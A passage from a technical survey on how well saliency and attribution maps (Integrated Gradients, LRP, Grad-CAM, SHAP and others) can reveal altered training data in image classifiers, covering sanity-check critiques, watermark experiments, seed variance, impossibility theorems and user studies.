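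The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation. A network with a single layer illustrates how convolution can have this effect. It slides a small filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then

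$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 0 at positions where the filter's output is negative and 1 elsewhere. In a uniform area, $a$ is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It changes only near edges. For example, take the pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 from the middle of a longer row and the filter $(-1, 2, -1)$. The filter's output is negative only at the last dark pixel, and the gradients are 0, 1, −2, 1, 0, 0. The map marks the edge although nobody has trained the filter.

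Another reason Integrated Gradients maps keep the image visible is the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues computed the maps with and without this factor while randomizing an Inception network layer by layer (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021). Without the factor, the SSIM between the original map and the later ones was about half as high as with it, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on. They recommend comparing both versions of a map to see how much of its structure comes from the image.

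### Objections to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test images were too simple. When a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a network with random weights may respond to the same pixels as a trained one. Even a perfect attribution method would then produce similar maps for both networks. They suspect a similar effect with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

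They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the added shape, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from those of an untrained network. Pairs of photographs gave similar results. When a photograph of an espresso next to one of a baboon had the label "espresso", the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

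Both digit networks learned from the same kind of images with different labels, so even Guided Backpropagation can reveal a shift in the training data. But this shift changed the whole task, and Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than measurements.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticize the test with random weights. SSIM depends on the covariance of two maps, which is close to zero if the maps are unrelated noise. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore do extremely well, because the test rewards low similarity. Since the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, the gradient method may have passed partly because its maps are noisy.

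They also argue that a correct map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomized. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever weights $g$ has. A correct map therefore has to stay dark there even when $g$ is random. Some architectures also preserve part of the output under randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits remained correlated with the old ones, because the network's skip connections carry activations past each layer.

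Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a different test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's confidence falls. So a method can fail the randomization test and still be good at finding the regions a trained model relies on.

These objections undermine the ranking of methods, but none of the critics dispute that a map must depend on the model to reveal the model's faults. The objections apply only partly to the label test, which trains a new network from scratch and so leaves no intact lower layers to preserve the map. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies, since a network that memorizes wrong labels for digits on a black background must use the digits. The objections affect the edge-detector comparison least. A map can trace an object convincingly whatever the network has learned, so a plausible map is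 no evidence of normal training. The 2018 tests do not measure how much a map changes after a realistic alteration of the training data.

### A watermark with and without a link to the label

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) addressed that question with three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures have a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with text, across the upper part. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark, so it does not predict the label. The last version has no watermarks. The researchers split the data in five ways and trained five small convolutional networks for each version and split. The table shows the networks' AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

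| Training data | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer predicted the label. Their scores fell less on the test set without watermarks, presumably because the missing watermark affects every picture alike and hardly changes how the network ranks them. An auditor with only unmarked pictures would see a score of 0.86 instead of 0.90.

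To measure the maps, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels under the watermark by the average importance of all pixels:

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $s_i$ the importance of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means the watermark pixels get twice the average importance. The researchers computed this value for every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Deconvolution (a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation) and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. The table gives the averages for dog pictures.

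| Test picture | Training data | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With watermark | Confounded | 1.36 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| With watermark | Balanced | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| With watermark | No watermarks | 1.72 | 2.31 | 2.26 | 2.17 | 2.87 |
| Without watermark | Confounded | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
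| Without watermark | Balanced | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Without watermark | No watermarks | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The watermark stood out in the maps of all the networks, including those that had never seen it. An edge filter gave similar values, 1.58 with the watermark and 1.05 without. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 percent. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

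Clark and colleagues found that LRP maps highlighted a watermark whether or not it predicted the label, and they conclude that the maps do this mainly because the watermark is conspicuous. This casts doubt on a well-known success from a 2019 clustering study, which used the same LRP settings and in which the maps drew attention to a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

A watermark can also help a network without predicting the label, so high importance after balanced training is not necessarily an error. Suppose one pixel contains the signal for the label plus the brightness of the watermark, $x_1 = y + s$, and another contains only the watermark, $x_2 = s$. The best classifier is $f = x_1 - x_2 = y$. Its gradients are 1 and −1, so both pixels get the same absolute importance, although the second contains no information about the label. Clark and colleagues call this kind of feature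 a suppressor, and a map of absolute values cannot distinguish it from a spurious cue.

The figure of 2 to 3 percent understates the effect of training, because it comes from marked and unmarked pictures taken together. The presence of the watermark causes so much variation in this mixture that little remains for anything else to explain. An auditor would compare different models' maps of the same marked pictures. For those alone, the published averages and standard errors allow a rough calculation. With LRP-αβ, the averages for confounded and balanced training differ by 0.32, and the values for the 720 dog pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.31. The training data then explain

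$$\frac{0.16^2}{0.16^2+0.31^2}\approx 0.21$$

or about a fifth of the variation. The same calculation gives between 11 and 28 percent for the other four methods. Each value is an average over five networks, which removes some of the random variation, so maps from a single network would separate the two kinds of training less well. Even so, the link to the label has a measurable effect on the maps. A person who sees a single map cannot recognize it, because she doesn't know whether a value of 1.8 is high or low for this watermark.

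### Networks that had never seen the watermark

Contrary to the other results in the table, all five methods assigned the watermark more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in either of the other groups. This difference explained 3 to 26 percent of the variation relative to confounded training and 10 to 33 percent relative to balanced training, again for marked and unmarked pictures together. Networks trained on many watermarked pictures may have learned to disregard most of the mark's edges, whereas other networks process them like the edges of an object.

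Saliency maps can therefore reveal one kind of training-data shift. Suppose the intended data contain no watermarks, but the delivered model was trained on data that did. If an auditor pastes the watermark onto test pictures, her reference models will assign it more importance than the delivered model does. She would probably expect the opposite from a model that relies on watermarks. The difference suggests that the watermark occurred in the training data, but not that it was tied to a label. This evidence is still useful after balanced training, which hardly changes the score on ordinary pictures.

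The maps also differ on pictures without the watermark. The region where it would be gets 1.15 to 1.24 times the average importance from networks trained without watermarks, but only 0.97 to 1.06 times the average after balanced training. Clark and colleagues write that the distributions for unmarked pictures are almost impossible to tell apart by eye, but with Deconvolution the averages differ by 0.23, and the standard deviation across pictures is below 0.1. This agrees with Denain and Steinhardt's finding that Integrated Gradients detected the printed-number models from pictures without numbers. An auditor who does not know where the watermark would be could average each model's maps over many ordinary pictures and look for a region that differs from the reference models' maps. It is uncertain whether this would work with a single suspect model, since the averages here come from five networks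 per group.

### Brightness and inverted colours

In their other experiment, Clark and colleagues altered the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these data reached an AUROC of 0.97 on similar test pictures. Their score fell to 0.87 on pictures with normalized lightness and to 0.64 on pictures where lightness was unrelated to class, so they evidently relied heavily on lightness.

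The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so the maps contained an importance value for each. The researchers divided the importance of lightness by the average for the three inputs. For four of the five methods, this ratio was high for bright pictures and low for dark ones, and it barely differed between networks trained on confounded, balanced and unaltered data. In the confounded data, darkness predicted "animal" exactly as well as brightness predicted "vehicle", so the lower importance of lightness in dark pictures cannot reflect what the networks had learned.

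Deconvolution was the exception. It assigned slightly more importance to lightness in both dark and bright pictures after confounded training, and showed no noticeable difference after the other kinds of training. A map should respond to such a cue this way, but the effect was small. In the watermark experiment, the method depended heavily on the picture.

Clark and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on edges or pixel values by repeating the watermark experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well, but the pale watermark now had low values. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark lowered the importance of its region instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on images with the watermark and showed no clear change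 for the others. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned the watermark more importance, as an edge detector would.

The factor that Kokhlikyan and colleagues examined is a likely reason for the reversal. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply the gradients by the pixel values when the baseline is zero, and LRP-ε does nearly the same in a ReLU network. A white mark encoded close to zero then gets little importance, as a black tag does under the usual encoding. Leaving out the factor might remove some of the picture's influence in both of Clark and colleagues' experiments, but it would not remove all of it, because LRP-αβ also uses the pixel values and did not reverse.

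The choice of methods limits how far these results extend. The study omits the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which did best in the 2018 tests. Of the methods included, Deconvolution is closely related to Guided Backpropagation and the rest use the pixel values directly, so their maps were likely to depend strongly on the picture. Clark and colleagues also used one simple type of network in each experiment and left the attribution methods on their default settings, partly to match the 2019 study.

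The 2026 study's use of absolute values may matter even more. Suppose three watermark pixels have attributions of 2, 1 and 1 for the class "dog" in one network and 2, −1 and −1 in another. The absolute values add up to 4 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 4 in the first and 0 in the second. A watermark should on balance count in favour of "dog" if it predicts that class, but not if it is meaningless. Signed maps might therefore separate confounded from balanced training much better. In the 2018 tests, too, the signs of the Integrated Gradients maps depended most on the learned weights. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the 2026 study or repeated it with signed maps or Grad-CAM.

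### Differences between random seeds

Woerl and colleagues measured how much the maps of normal models vary. They trained 30 networks on the same data with different random starting weights, then computed the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's importance across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole image:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

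The gradient maps of 30 ResNet-18 networks trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, had a ratio of 0.59, so the random part was 70 percent larger than the part the networks shared. The networks nevertheless had similar accuracies, all between 87 and 89 percent.

The ratio also indicates how similar the maps of two normal models are. If the random parts are independent, the expected cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for unrelated ones, is about

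$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2}$$

The table lists the ratios for ResNet-18 on Imagenette and the similarities that follow from them. The last column shows how large a change in importance must be to stand out, as explained below.

| Method | SNR | Similarity of two normal maps | Smallest noticeable change, relative to typical importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 5.4 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 3.5 |
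| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

Grad-CAM was by far the most stable, partly because its maps are coarse. SHAP had the lowest ratio, although it did well at finding planted cues. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which responds closely to the features a model uses may also respond more to differences between models. Normal networks may rely on different features of the same object, such as a dog's ears or its fur. If so, the variation is real information about each network, but it hides the effect of the data from an auditor.

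Starting weights account for only part of the variation. When a group of networks had the same starting weights and differed only in the random choices during training, the ratio for the gradient rose from 0.69 to 0.83. Wider networks had less variation and deeper ones had more. These results come from small datasets, and the amount of variation may well differ for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

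Averaging the maps of $n$ networks reduces the random part by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 30 networks, the ratio rises about 5.5-fold, which brings it above 1 for every method in the table. Unfortunately, an auditor can average her reference models but usually has only one suspect. The difference between the suspect's importance value for a pixel and the average of $n$ reference models has a standard deviation of

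$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With twelve reference models, this is $1.04\,\sigma$, and it never falls below $\sigma$, however many she trains. If she requires a difference of two standard deviations, the change in importance must exceed $2.08\,\sigma$. For a typical pixel, $\sigma$ equals the typical importance divided by the SNR, which gives the last column of the table. With the gradient, a pixel's importance has to change by about 3.5 times the typical value. The change might be that large if a tag went from background to the brightest spot on the map, but not if importance shifted slightly from a musician's mouth to her hands.

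The auditor can also average over pictures. Suppose a network's deviations from the norm consist of a part that recurs on every picture, with standard deviation $\tau$, and a part that varies from picture to picture, with standard deviation $s$. An average over $k$ pictures then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{k}}$$

With invented values of $\tau = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, this is 0.51 for one picture, 0.12 for 50 and still 0.10 for 5,000. Adding pictures helps a lot at first, but it cannot reveal a change smaller than the differences that persist between normal models. The same limit applies to Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score.

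The size of the persistent part depends on what the auditor measures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates their importance between models. With ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, most of these correlations remained highly stable across random seeds, although attribution maps can vary. An auditor may therefore be able to detect much smaller shifts by summarising many maps than by comparing individual pixels, provided the shift affects the same regions in many images.

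## Why changes without a location escape the map

Some training-data shifts would stay hidden even if saliency maps had no random variation. A map assigns importance to places in the image, so it can show that a model uses a region but not which property of that region it uses. This hardly matters for a hospital tag, which has its own region. Blur, hue and brightness occupy the same region as the object, and most methods did badly on such cues in the planted-cue tests.

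### Where the model looks and what it uses there

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For three people of very different ages, the maps all highlight the region around the eyes. A closer analysis suggests that the network relied on large irises and round eyes to recognize a small child, and on heavy wrinkles to recognize someone over 60. Similarly, the map for a northern flicker, a woodpecker, highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the network used their colour or shape. The maps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species, so they would probably look much the same if altered training data had taught the network to rely on a red tint.

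Brightness is a clearer case because it belongs to the whole picture. Take a picture of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model that uses only their mean $\bar x$:

$$f(x) = 10\,(\bar x - 0.4) = 10\,(0.5 - 0.4) = 1$$

Each pixel supplies a quarter of the mean, so the gradient is $10/4 = 2.5$ everywhere. Multiplying it by the pixel values gives

$$(0.5,\; 1.0,\; 1.5,\; 2.0)$$

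This map is the picture multiplied by 2.5. For a photograph of a white dog on a dark lawn, it would show a white dog, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the model had recognized the dog. But shuffling the pixels would make the dog unrecognizable without changing the logit.

The method has made no error. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same four values, and they pass the completeness check because their sum equals $f(x) - f(0) = 1 - (-4) = 5$. With a grey baseline of 0.4, the values become −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.0, which is still a copy of the picture with a constant subtracted. The plain gradient is more informative because a flat map is unusual, but the map has no spot that would draw a viewer's attention.

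A real network would use brightness alongside the object, which makes the cue harder to see. Suppose a tag of 20 by 20 pixels adds 1 to the logit of a network with 224 by 224 inputs. If that contribution is spread evenly over the tag, each pixel gets 1/400. If overall brightness adds the same amount, each of the image's 50,176 pixels gets 1/50,176, about 125 times less. If the rest of the picture contributes 10 to the logit, brightness changes the importance of a typical pixel by no more than about a tenth. Woerl and colleagues' measurements imply that the importance of a single pixel in an Integrated Gradients map has to change by about three times the typical value to stand out from the variation between normal models.

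An attribution map can hide a hue cue completely if it adds up the attributions of each pixel's colour channels, which *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes is common. Suppose a model computes $3(R - G)$ from the red and green values of a pixel. If both values are 0.6, the attributions are 1.8 for red and −1.8 for green. They sum to zero, so the map is dark at this pixel, although raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by 0.1 would add 0.6 to the logit.

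### Missing classes and blurred faces

When developers remove a class from the training data or blur the faces in it, the network fails to learn something. No part of a picture corresponds to the missing knowledge, so the attribution map has nothing to highlight.

Even normal networks can use the absence of a feature as evidence, which creates a related difficulty. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence as a case where adding a concept to the input lowers a neuron's activation. For example, a network can recognize an Irish setter partly because the picture doesn't show another breed's snout. Let the setter's logit be $f = a - b$, where $a$ measures setter features and $b$ measures spaniel features. For a setter with $a=1$ and $b=0$, gradient times input gives 1 to the setter features and 0 to the spaniel features. The map can't show that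 a spaniel's snout would have reduced the logit to zero, because the picture contains no such snout.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for the class "setter" on pictures of other classes. On a picture of a spaniel with $a=0$ and $b=1$, the spaniel features get an attribution of −1, which shows that they count against "setter". Maps of absolute values lose this information because they drop the sign. The researchers tried the method on a small network they had built by hand to respond to left-to-right motion and to be inhibited by right-to-left motion. Ordinary attribution highlighted only the motion that was present, while the new maps also showed the inhibiting motion. However, gradients are noisy, so a negative value does not prove that the network encodes an absence.

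This method might reveal a missing class if the network still has an output for it. Without pictures of the class, every training step pushes its logit down. In a ResNet, the features $h(x)$ entering the last layer are never negative, so apart from effects such as weight decay, these steps can only lower the class weights $w_k$ from their random starting values. If the missing class is "backpack", its map on a picture of a backpack should then show mostly negative evidence, and the Grad-CAM version, which sets negative values to zero, should be nearly black. In a normal network, the same map would highlight the backpack.

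Denain and Steinhardt's experiment couldn't show this, because they made maps only for the predicted class. But an auditor who has pictures of backpacks doesn't need the map, since the predictions already reveal the problem.

Blurred faces are harder to detect, because the model may still recognize the harmonica. If importance has moved from the mouth to the hands, a single map highlights the hands and looks unremarkable, since they are a sensible place to look for a harmonica. A viewer can notice that the mouth gets too little importance only if she knows how much it normally gets. This is probably why comparison with reference models picked out harmonica pictures fairly well in Denain and Steinhardt's experiment.

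### A different map for the same model

Maps can also change when the model still uses the picture in the same way. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed input invariance, the requirement that a transformation of the input should not affect the map if it affects neither the model's predictions nor its sensitivity to the input.

They tested this by adding a constant $m$ to every input and correcting the bias of the first layer. If a neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$, the corrected neuron has the bias $b - w\cdot m$, so that

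$$w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same values as before. The table shows an example with two pixels, weights of 1 and 2, and a constant of 2. In the original encoding, black has the value 0.

| | Original encoding | 2 added to every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Bias | 0 | −6 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (5, 6) |
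| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, 2) | (5, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

Gradient times input ranks the first pixel higher in the original encoding and the second pixel higher after the shift, although the two models treat the picture identically. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline is always zero. If the baseline is instead black, it shifts with the picture to (2, 2), so the differences from the baseline are still 3 and 1 and the attributions stay at 3 and 2.

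Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They encoded the pixels from 0 to 1 for one version and from −1 to 0 for the other, and both versions were 98.3 percent accurate. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps.

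The black baseline fails if the added constant differs from pixel to pixel. When the researchers added a faint checkerboard to every picture and corrected the bias, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with both baselines. They also constructed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. In the two-pixel example, suppose the shift is (0, 4), so the input becomes (3, 5) and the bias −8. A baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and 10. A baseline of (0, 4), which is a black picture after the shift, restores the values 3 and 2. The auditor therefore has to apply the same shift to the baseline, which is only possible if the shift is known.

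For an auditor, the main risk here is a false alarm. Two developers may train equivalent classifiers on the same photographs but encode the pixels differently. If she uses a baseline of zeros for both, the classifiers' maps will differ, and she may attribute the difference to the training data. Choosing the right baseline prevents that error, but it cannot make a brightness cue visible in the map, as the four-pixel example showed.

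### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline image, or minus the average output if there are several baselines. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

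A model with a single pixel shows why completeness causes trouble. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Every complete method must then assign the pixel $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the model does in between. Consider two models:

$$f_A(x) = \min(2x,\,1), \qquad f_B(x) = \min(4x,\; 3-2x)$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so the pixel gets an attribution of 1 in each. But around $x=1$, small changes to the pixel don't affect the first model's output, while the second model's output falls as the pixel gets brighter. A third model that always outputs 1 behaves like the first around $x=1$ but gives the pixel an attribution of 0. The attribution therefore doesn't determine whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when the pixel changes slightly from its actual value.

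The theorem extends this to pictures with many pixels. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model when one pixel varies within a small interval, for instance "no reaction" and "some reaction". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest among all models with the second. For any decision rule that uses only the attributions for this picture,

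$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two assumptions are necessary. First, the pixel must vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the interval in question, as a black baseline does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in the specified way near the picture and continue in two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods identify their behaviour correctly.

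The result concerns the worst case, so a method could still work well on the networks that training usually produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks each on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether the attributions identified the pixels that the output was most sensitive to. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as random guessing. The test is severe because single pixels rarely matter much to an image classifier, and it provides little evidence about how the methods would handle a tag that covers hundreds of pixels.

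The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in a pixel, their test never reports a reaction where there is none, and with $n$ evaluations it detects a reaction of size $\varepsilon$ within an interval of length $\delta$ with a probability of

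$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations are enough to reach 92 percent. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that reaching more than 90 percent would take about 20,000, because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The user must also know which pixels to vary.

The theorem rules out any guarantee about a model's behaviour based on its attributions for one picture, so an auditor can't conclude from two identical maps that the models behave alike. It doesn't cover comparing a suspect model with reference models, because trained models may still differ in regular ways that show up across many maps.

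Even a perfect attribution method would produce maps that each describe how the model processes one picture, which gives little basis for predicting what the model will do with very different ones. For the pictures she has, the auditor can already examine the predictions and look for features that go with particular errors, so it is doubtful how much the maps add to a careful study of the test results.

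This argument is convincing for a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in the test set. It is weaker when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because its predictions then look normal. Integrated Gradients also detected models trained on pictures with printed numbers, even when the test pictures had none, so comparing maps can sometimes reveal more than the model's behaviour on the same pictures.

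### Maps of scales, colours and concepts

Importance values don't have to refer to pixels. The four-pixel picture can also be described by its mean $a$, a contrast $b$ between its two halves, and the contrasts $c_1$ and $c_2$ within each half:

$$x = (a+b+c_1,\; a+b-c_1,\; a-b+c_2,\; a-b-c_2)$$

Here $a = 0.5$, $b=-0.2$ and $c_1 = c_2 = -0.1$. The brightness model has a gradient of 10 for $a$ and 0 for the other three. Gradient times input gives $(5, 0, 0, 0)$. The total is the same as before, but the map now shows that the model uses only the mean.

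These four numbers are a simple wavelet transform. Wavelets describe a picture by patterns of different sizes, each confined to a small area, so they preserve rough positions as well as scale. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) introduced a method that masks parts of the wavelet transform and measures how the model's output changes. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead, which takes far fewer runs of the model. If $z$ is the wavelet transform of $x$, the chain rule gives

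$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_k}$$

The gradients are the same as for an ordinary map and only their grouping changes, so faint contributions from thousands of pixels can add up to one large value.

Kasmi and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet with three adversarially trained ones. They added up the importance of each scale and averaged the totals over 1,000 ImageNet maps. The normal network relied more on fine scales, as earlier experiments with filtered pictures had suggested. This is direct evidence that a change of coordinates can reveal a training difference that has no fixed place in the image. By contrast, in Moayeri and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM did not reveal that adversarially trained models relied more on the background. But adversarial training is a large change that affects every class,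 so Kasmi and colleagues' result doesn't show that their method would detect a slight blur in one class.

The researchers also measured how quickly the model's confidence rises when they insert the most important features and falls when they delete them. On ImageNet, the wavelet version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion, where a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303, and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.113 for both. The paper defines faithfulness as the difference between the two scores, but it reports 0.370 for the wavelet method instead of 0.398. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. A greater concern is that the test may have deleted wavelets for one method and pixels for the others. Deleting a coarse wavelet alters a much larger part of the picture, so part of the wavelet method's advantage would then come from the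 choice of features.

Changing the coordinates does not remove the other limits. The wavelet version of Integrated Gradients is still complete and linear with respect to wavelets, so the impossibility theorem still applies. Multiplying by the input also remains a problem. In the four-pixel example, the attribution of the mean is 5, but with the same model it would be 8 for a picture with a mean of 0.8. This may be why the importance of the lightness channel in Clark and colleagues' study mostly followed the brightness of the test picture. The gradient for the mean is 10 in both cases and would be a better measure of how much the model relies on brightness.

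Separate maps for each colour are another option. RISE, an existing method, covers random parts of the picture and averages the model's confidence over the versions in which a given pixel remains visible. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, extended it by covering the parts with red, green, blue, white or black. The importance of colour $k$ at pixel $\lambda$ is

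$$S(\lambda, k) = \mathbb E\big[f \mid \lambda \text{ has colour } k\big] - \mathbb E\big[f \mid \lambda \text{ is uncovered}\big]$$

If covering part of the image lowers the model's confidence whatever the colour of the patch, the model probably uses the shape or texture there. If a red patch has no effect on a red sign but a blue one does, the model uses the colour.

To evaluate the maps, the researchers covered the most important pixels with the most damaging colour and measured the average confidence that remained. For a ResNet-50 trained on traffic signs, the value was 0.020, compared with 0.063 for RISE and 0.129 for LIME. On ImageNet, the values were much closer, at 0.098, 0.105 and 0.115. The measure favours a method that can choose the colour, but the contrast between the datasets is plausible, since colour matters more for traffic signs. The method can also show that something is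 missing from an image. The network had misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles", and the maps suggested that a red centre would have increased its confidence in the right answer. The researchers suspect that overexposure had removed the colour. They also propose blurring parts of the picture to measure the importance of sharpness, but did not test this.

ImageNet classes differ greatly in how much they depend on colour. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that swapping the colour channels of correctly classified pictures stopped the network from recognizing any of the 31 redbones (a reddish breed of dog) or 28 potpies. Zebras and electric fans were among the least affected classes. Strong reliance on colour is therefore normal for some classes, so an auditor who finds it in a suspect model still needs reference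 models to tell whether an altered hue in the training data caused it.

Achtibat and colleagues divide the map by concept instead. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, applies LRP but lets relevance pass through only one chosen channel of a layer. The resulting map shows where in the image that channel mattered, and its total relevance shows how much. To find out what the channel responds to, the method collects the images in which the channel had the most relevance. For the northern flicker, the dotted texture of the plumage was the most important feature, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. The researchers also describe how to start from a suspicious feature in one class and search for other classes that use the same channel.

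Researchers name the concepts by interpreting the example pictures themselves, and blur or brightness may not have its own channel. Comparing a suspect model with reference models is also harder with channels than with wavelet scales or colours, which mean the same thing in every model. A channel that responds to dots in one network may respond to something else in another network with a different random seed, so the auditor would first have to match the channels.

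## Whether people or algorithms can read the difference

A map can contain evidence of altered training data that an auditor doesn't notice. She usually has to look for it in a limited number of pictures, without a list of possible faults. Researchers have tested how well people recognize such evidence, mostly with ordinary saliency maps, and have also trained programs to recognize it.

### What people notice

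In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants looked at pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and its gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

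Participants gave a normal model median ratings of 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They gave a defective model, which relied on planted backgrounds, 2, 2 and 3. They were clearly more sceptical of the defective model with the first two methods, and with all three, most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants would still have recommended the defective model.

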